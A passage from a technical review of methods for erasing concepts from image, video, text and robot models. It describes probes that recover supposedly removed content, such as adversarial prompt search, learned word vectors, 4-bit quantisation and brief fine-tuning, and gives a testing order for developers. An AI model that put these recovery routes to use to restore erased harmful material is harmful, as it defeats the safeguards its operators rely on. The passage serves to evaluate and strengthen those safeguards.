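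Classifier guidance also revealed traces of removed concepts in models where other probes had not. In the last test, gradient ascent and the task vector method tended to replace a concept with the same neighbouring concept each time, while ESD produced varied pictures. Lu and colleagues conclude that most current methods rely on avoidance, though they caution that the two categories overlap.

### Similar probes for text, video and robots

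The probes used on image generators have counterparts for other models. For text, the MUSE benchmark gives a model the opening of a removed news article or book passage as context and measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original. Researchers have run each test for which the table names an example.

| Probe | Text | Video | Robot actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for an input | Find tokens that make the model answer, as in the GCG attack on ELM | Find adversarial prompts, as in the attacks on FADE | Find instructions or camera images that trigger the behaviour |
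| Supply context | Give the start of a removed passage, as in MUSE | Give the first frames or a half-denoised clip | Start the task with the original policy, as in SAFI's test |
| Change the path | Sample many answers with more randomness | Add noise at each denoising step | Vary the starting position or sample several movements |
| Steer with a classifier | Push the activations towards the subject | Push the unfinished clip towards the concept | Push the predicted movement towards the behaviour |
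| Vary the edit's strength | Compare the replacement answers | Compare the replacement clips | Compare the replacement movements |

### PROBE: searching an edited video generator

*PROBE* (Xie, Zhang and Liu, 2026) adapts textual inversion to video. It freezes the edited model and learns a word vector from clips of the concept that the unedited model generated. The paper tests one method that trains adapters (T2VUnlearning) and two run-time methods (negative prompting and SAFREE, which adjusts cross-attention during generation). The table gives the percentage of nudity detected before and after probing.

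| Model | Unedited | Negative prompting | SAFREE | T2VUnlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CogVideoX-2B | 56.1 | 42.8 → 56.2 | 35.2 → 56.2 | 19.6 → 28.9 |
| CogVideoX-5B | 56.1 | 47.1 → 61.8 | 38.5 → 58.3 | 11.1 → 12.4 |
| Wan2.2-5B | 67.3 | 56.1 → 65.3 | 45.8 → 51.7 | 18.6 → 31.3 |

The two run-time methods leave the weights unchanged, so the concept must still be in the model. This makes their results a useful check on the probe. The probe recovered nearly all of the nudity in most cases, but less of it with T2VUnlearning.

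The probe was less sensitive to objects. On CogVideoX-2B, a classifier recognised the object in 56.2% of cases before any intervention. Probing raised the recognition rate from 14.5% to 19.5% with SAFREE and from 7.4% to 10.3% with T2VUnlearning. SAFREE doesn't remove anything from the weights, yet its rate after probing was still only about a third of the original. A low rate after probing is therefore weak evidence that T2VUnlearning removed the objects.

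Xie and colleagues argue that anything the probe recovers must already be in the frozen weights. This is too strong, because the word vector can learn from the example clips. They add a second loss to keep the vector from learning things that often accompany the concept, such as grass and leashes for a dog. The loss compares the predicted clean clip $\hat z_0$ with the real one $z_0$, but

$$\hat z_0 - z_0 = \frac{\sigma_t}{\alpha_t}\,(\epsilon - \hat\epsilon)$$

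where $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the amounts of clip and noise in the mixture. At any given step, this is just the ordinary noise-prediction error multiplied by a constant. The second loss therefore changes how much each step counts, and doesn't test separately for the dog. Recovery was weaker without it, so the weighting does seem to help.

They also plot the average detection score for each frame. With the run-time methods, parachutes reappeared most strongly in certain early and middle frames, while T2VUnlearning's scores stayed near zero. For nudity, they describe a gradual rise over the clip. But with negative prompting, scores varied between frames by only about 0.01 around an average of 0.26, so any rise was tiny. Averaging over clips can also hide brief returns that happen at different times in different clips. FADE's frame-reactivation gap is designed to catch these.

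### Quantisation can bring removed text back

Rounding the weights to 4 bits reduced VLA-Forget's forgetting by only a few points, but quantisation can affect edited language models much more. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent and NPO on MUSE. When the methods also protected retained text, the models kept on average 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after 4-bit quantisation.

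The table shows some of the results for the Harry Potter books. The verbatim score measures how closely the model's continuation matches the original text.

| Version | Verbatim, full precision | Verbatim, 8-bit | Verbatim, 4-bit | Retained knowledge, full precision | Retained knowledge, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 | 62.0 |
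| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| KL minimisation | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 33.7 | 51.3 |
| NPO with retained text | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 | 53.2 |

At full precision, the model edited with KL minimisation scores about the same as a model never trained on the books. When both the edited model and the original are quantised to 4 bits, the edited one reproduces almost as much text as the original. The model edited with gradient ascent passes the test only because the editing has destroyed it.

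As with VLA-Forget, rounding can cancel small changes to the weights. With $N$ bits per weight, the step between allowed values is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight is 200, the rounding step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. An edit that moves a weight from 0 to 5 disappears at 4 bits, because every value between −12.5 and 12.5 becomes 0, but it survives at 8 bits. The same edit can survive at 4 bits if the weight starts close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it, so *QUAIL* (2026) treats the loss of an edit as probabilistic. If weights are evenly spread, a change of 5 crosses a 4-bit boundary about one time in five. Methods that protect other knowledge usually make small changes, so their edits are especially likely to be lost.

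Zhang and colleagues tried making larger changes to only the most relevant parts of the model. With this remedy, the verbatim score for KL minimisation stayed at 16.4 after 4-bit quantisation, but retained knowledge was 35.5, compared with 51.3 without it.

Later methods show that quantisation doesn't have to undo an edit. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) trains adapters with a higher learning rate and merges them into Llama-2-7B before quantising it. It reports verbatim and knowledge scores near zero for KL minimisation on the books at 4 bits. For NPO with retained text, adapters raised retained knowledge at 4 bits from 50.2 to 58.1. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at either precision, but some loss of utility at 4 bits. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit quantisation raised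 the knowledge score on removed news articles by 9.4 points to 28.8, still below the 33.1 that Zhang and colleagues measured for a retrained model at full precision.

Removed knowledge may return if the adapters are kept separate from the model. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) rounded the adapters' weights to 4 bits on Llama-3-8B. This raised accuracy on removed TOFU questions from 2.8% to 26.2% for the model unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 0.8% to 15.1% for the one unlearned with gradient difference. Merging the adapters into the model prevented this recovery. The paper's own remedy held accuracy on removed questions at 4.4%, but accuracy on retained questions was only 4.5%, compared with 52.1% for gradient ascent at full precision.

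Khan and Sohel's data don't support their claim that 8-bit quantisation is harmless. At full precision, the model treated with NPO still answered 63.6% of questions about the targeted knowledge correctly, so NPO had not removed it. The 8-bit version scored 0%, as did the 8-bit versions for every other method, which suggests that Khan and Sohel's 8-bit procedure broke the models. Zhang and colleagues' results are better evidence that 8-bit quantisation usually preserves an edit.

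### A practical order of tests

The tests that take the least effort should come first, since an edit that fails when the concept is requested directly needs no further testing. A short check of ordinary tasks is also worth running at the start, because a broken model can pass the first six tests below.

1. **Plain requests.** A pass shows that the edit works when a user asks for the concept directly. It doesn't distinguish removal from avoidance.
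2. **Paraphrases and held-out examples.** *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) recommends testing aliases, unfamiliar styles and combinations with other concepts. GEMMU showed why the pictures should also be new. A pass shows that the edit isn't tied to its training examples, but not that it can withstand a deliberate attack.
3. **Adversarial prompts.** In *M-ErasureBench* (2025), such prompts raised the rate at which removed concepts appeared from 26.5% to 66.7% for ESD and from 18.5% to 36.9% for UCE. The rate for Receler, a method trained against adversarial prompts, stayed at about 15%. A pass covers only the kinds of attack in the test.
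4. **Supplied context.** The tester gives the model part of a picture, passage or task, and gives an agent its usual memory and tools. A pass shows that these particular cues don't restore the concept. A failure needs a comparison with a model that never learned it, because the context may contain the answer.
5. **Compression.** The tester repeats the earlier tests on every format that the developer will release. A pass applies only to that format and way of merging adapters.
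6. **Brief retraining.** For text, the training passages should leave out the answers to the test questions, as they did in the test by Gur-Arieh and colleagues. For images, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, found that concepts removed with UCE and ESD often returned after minimal fine-tuning. Even EMBER's best combination on Llama let some knowledge return. A pass shows that the concept is hard to relearn with that amount of data and training, not that nobody could restore it with more.
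7. **Ordinary tasks.** These should include close neighbours of the concept, because *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025) found that removal often damages similar and related concepts. *OPSD-Erase* (2026) describes an ESD-style edit that produced fewer unsafe pictures than its own method but could no longer follow harmless prompts well. A pass shows that the model is still useful for the tasks tested. It says nothing about whether the concept is gone.

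How much testing is needed depends on who will have the model. A company can give less priority to testing whether brief retraining restores the concept only if it keeps the weights private.

### When the concept has harmless uses

A model can pass every removal test and still block legitimate requests. For example, an edit that removes guns may also prevent a museum from illustrating a history exhibit. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *ABCDE*, argue that a system should use context to decide whether to suppress a concept before deciding how, an approach they call intent-aware concept erasure.

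Their system uses a language-model agent to decide whether the concept must be removed. If so, the agent changes the prompt as little as possible, checks the resulting picture and revises the prompt if necessary. The generator's weights stay the same.

To test this, they wrote 500 prompts about ten objects and 100 about five artists' styles. Each concept appears both in contexts where the system should remove it and in others where it should stay. They report much higher precision (the share of removals that were justified) than methods that always remove the concept. They also report strong recall (the share of necessary removals that the system made).

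The test favours a system that considers context, because if half the prompts call for removal, a perfect unconditional edit has 100% recall but only 50% precision. The result shows that the agent can tell the test's two kinds of context apart, but not that it can recognise a user who lies about their purpose. Such a user might get the image by making a false claim about a museum exhibit.

A weight edit doesn't depend on the user's honesty and, unlike the agent's check, stays in place when someone runs an open model directly. This makes it the better choice for open models and for material with no acceptable use, such as sexual images of children. However, the probes show that many edits don't permanently remove the concept and only make it harder to reach.

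Liu and Zhang's argument is more convincing for a hosted service. A context check there has the same advantages as an access rule for an agent, because the operator can reverse a bad decision and treat a museum differently from a user who wants to make threats. The check suits concepts that are harmful only in some settings, and the operator can add a weight edit for the few concepts the model should never produce.
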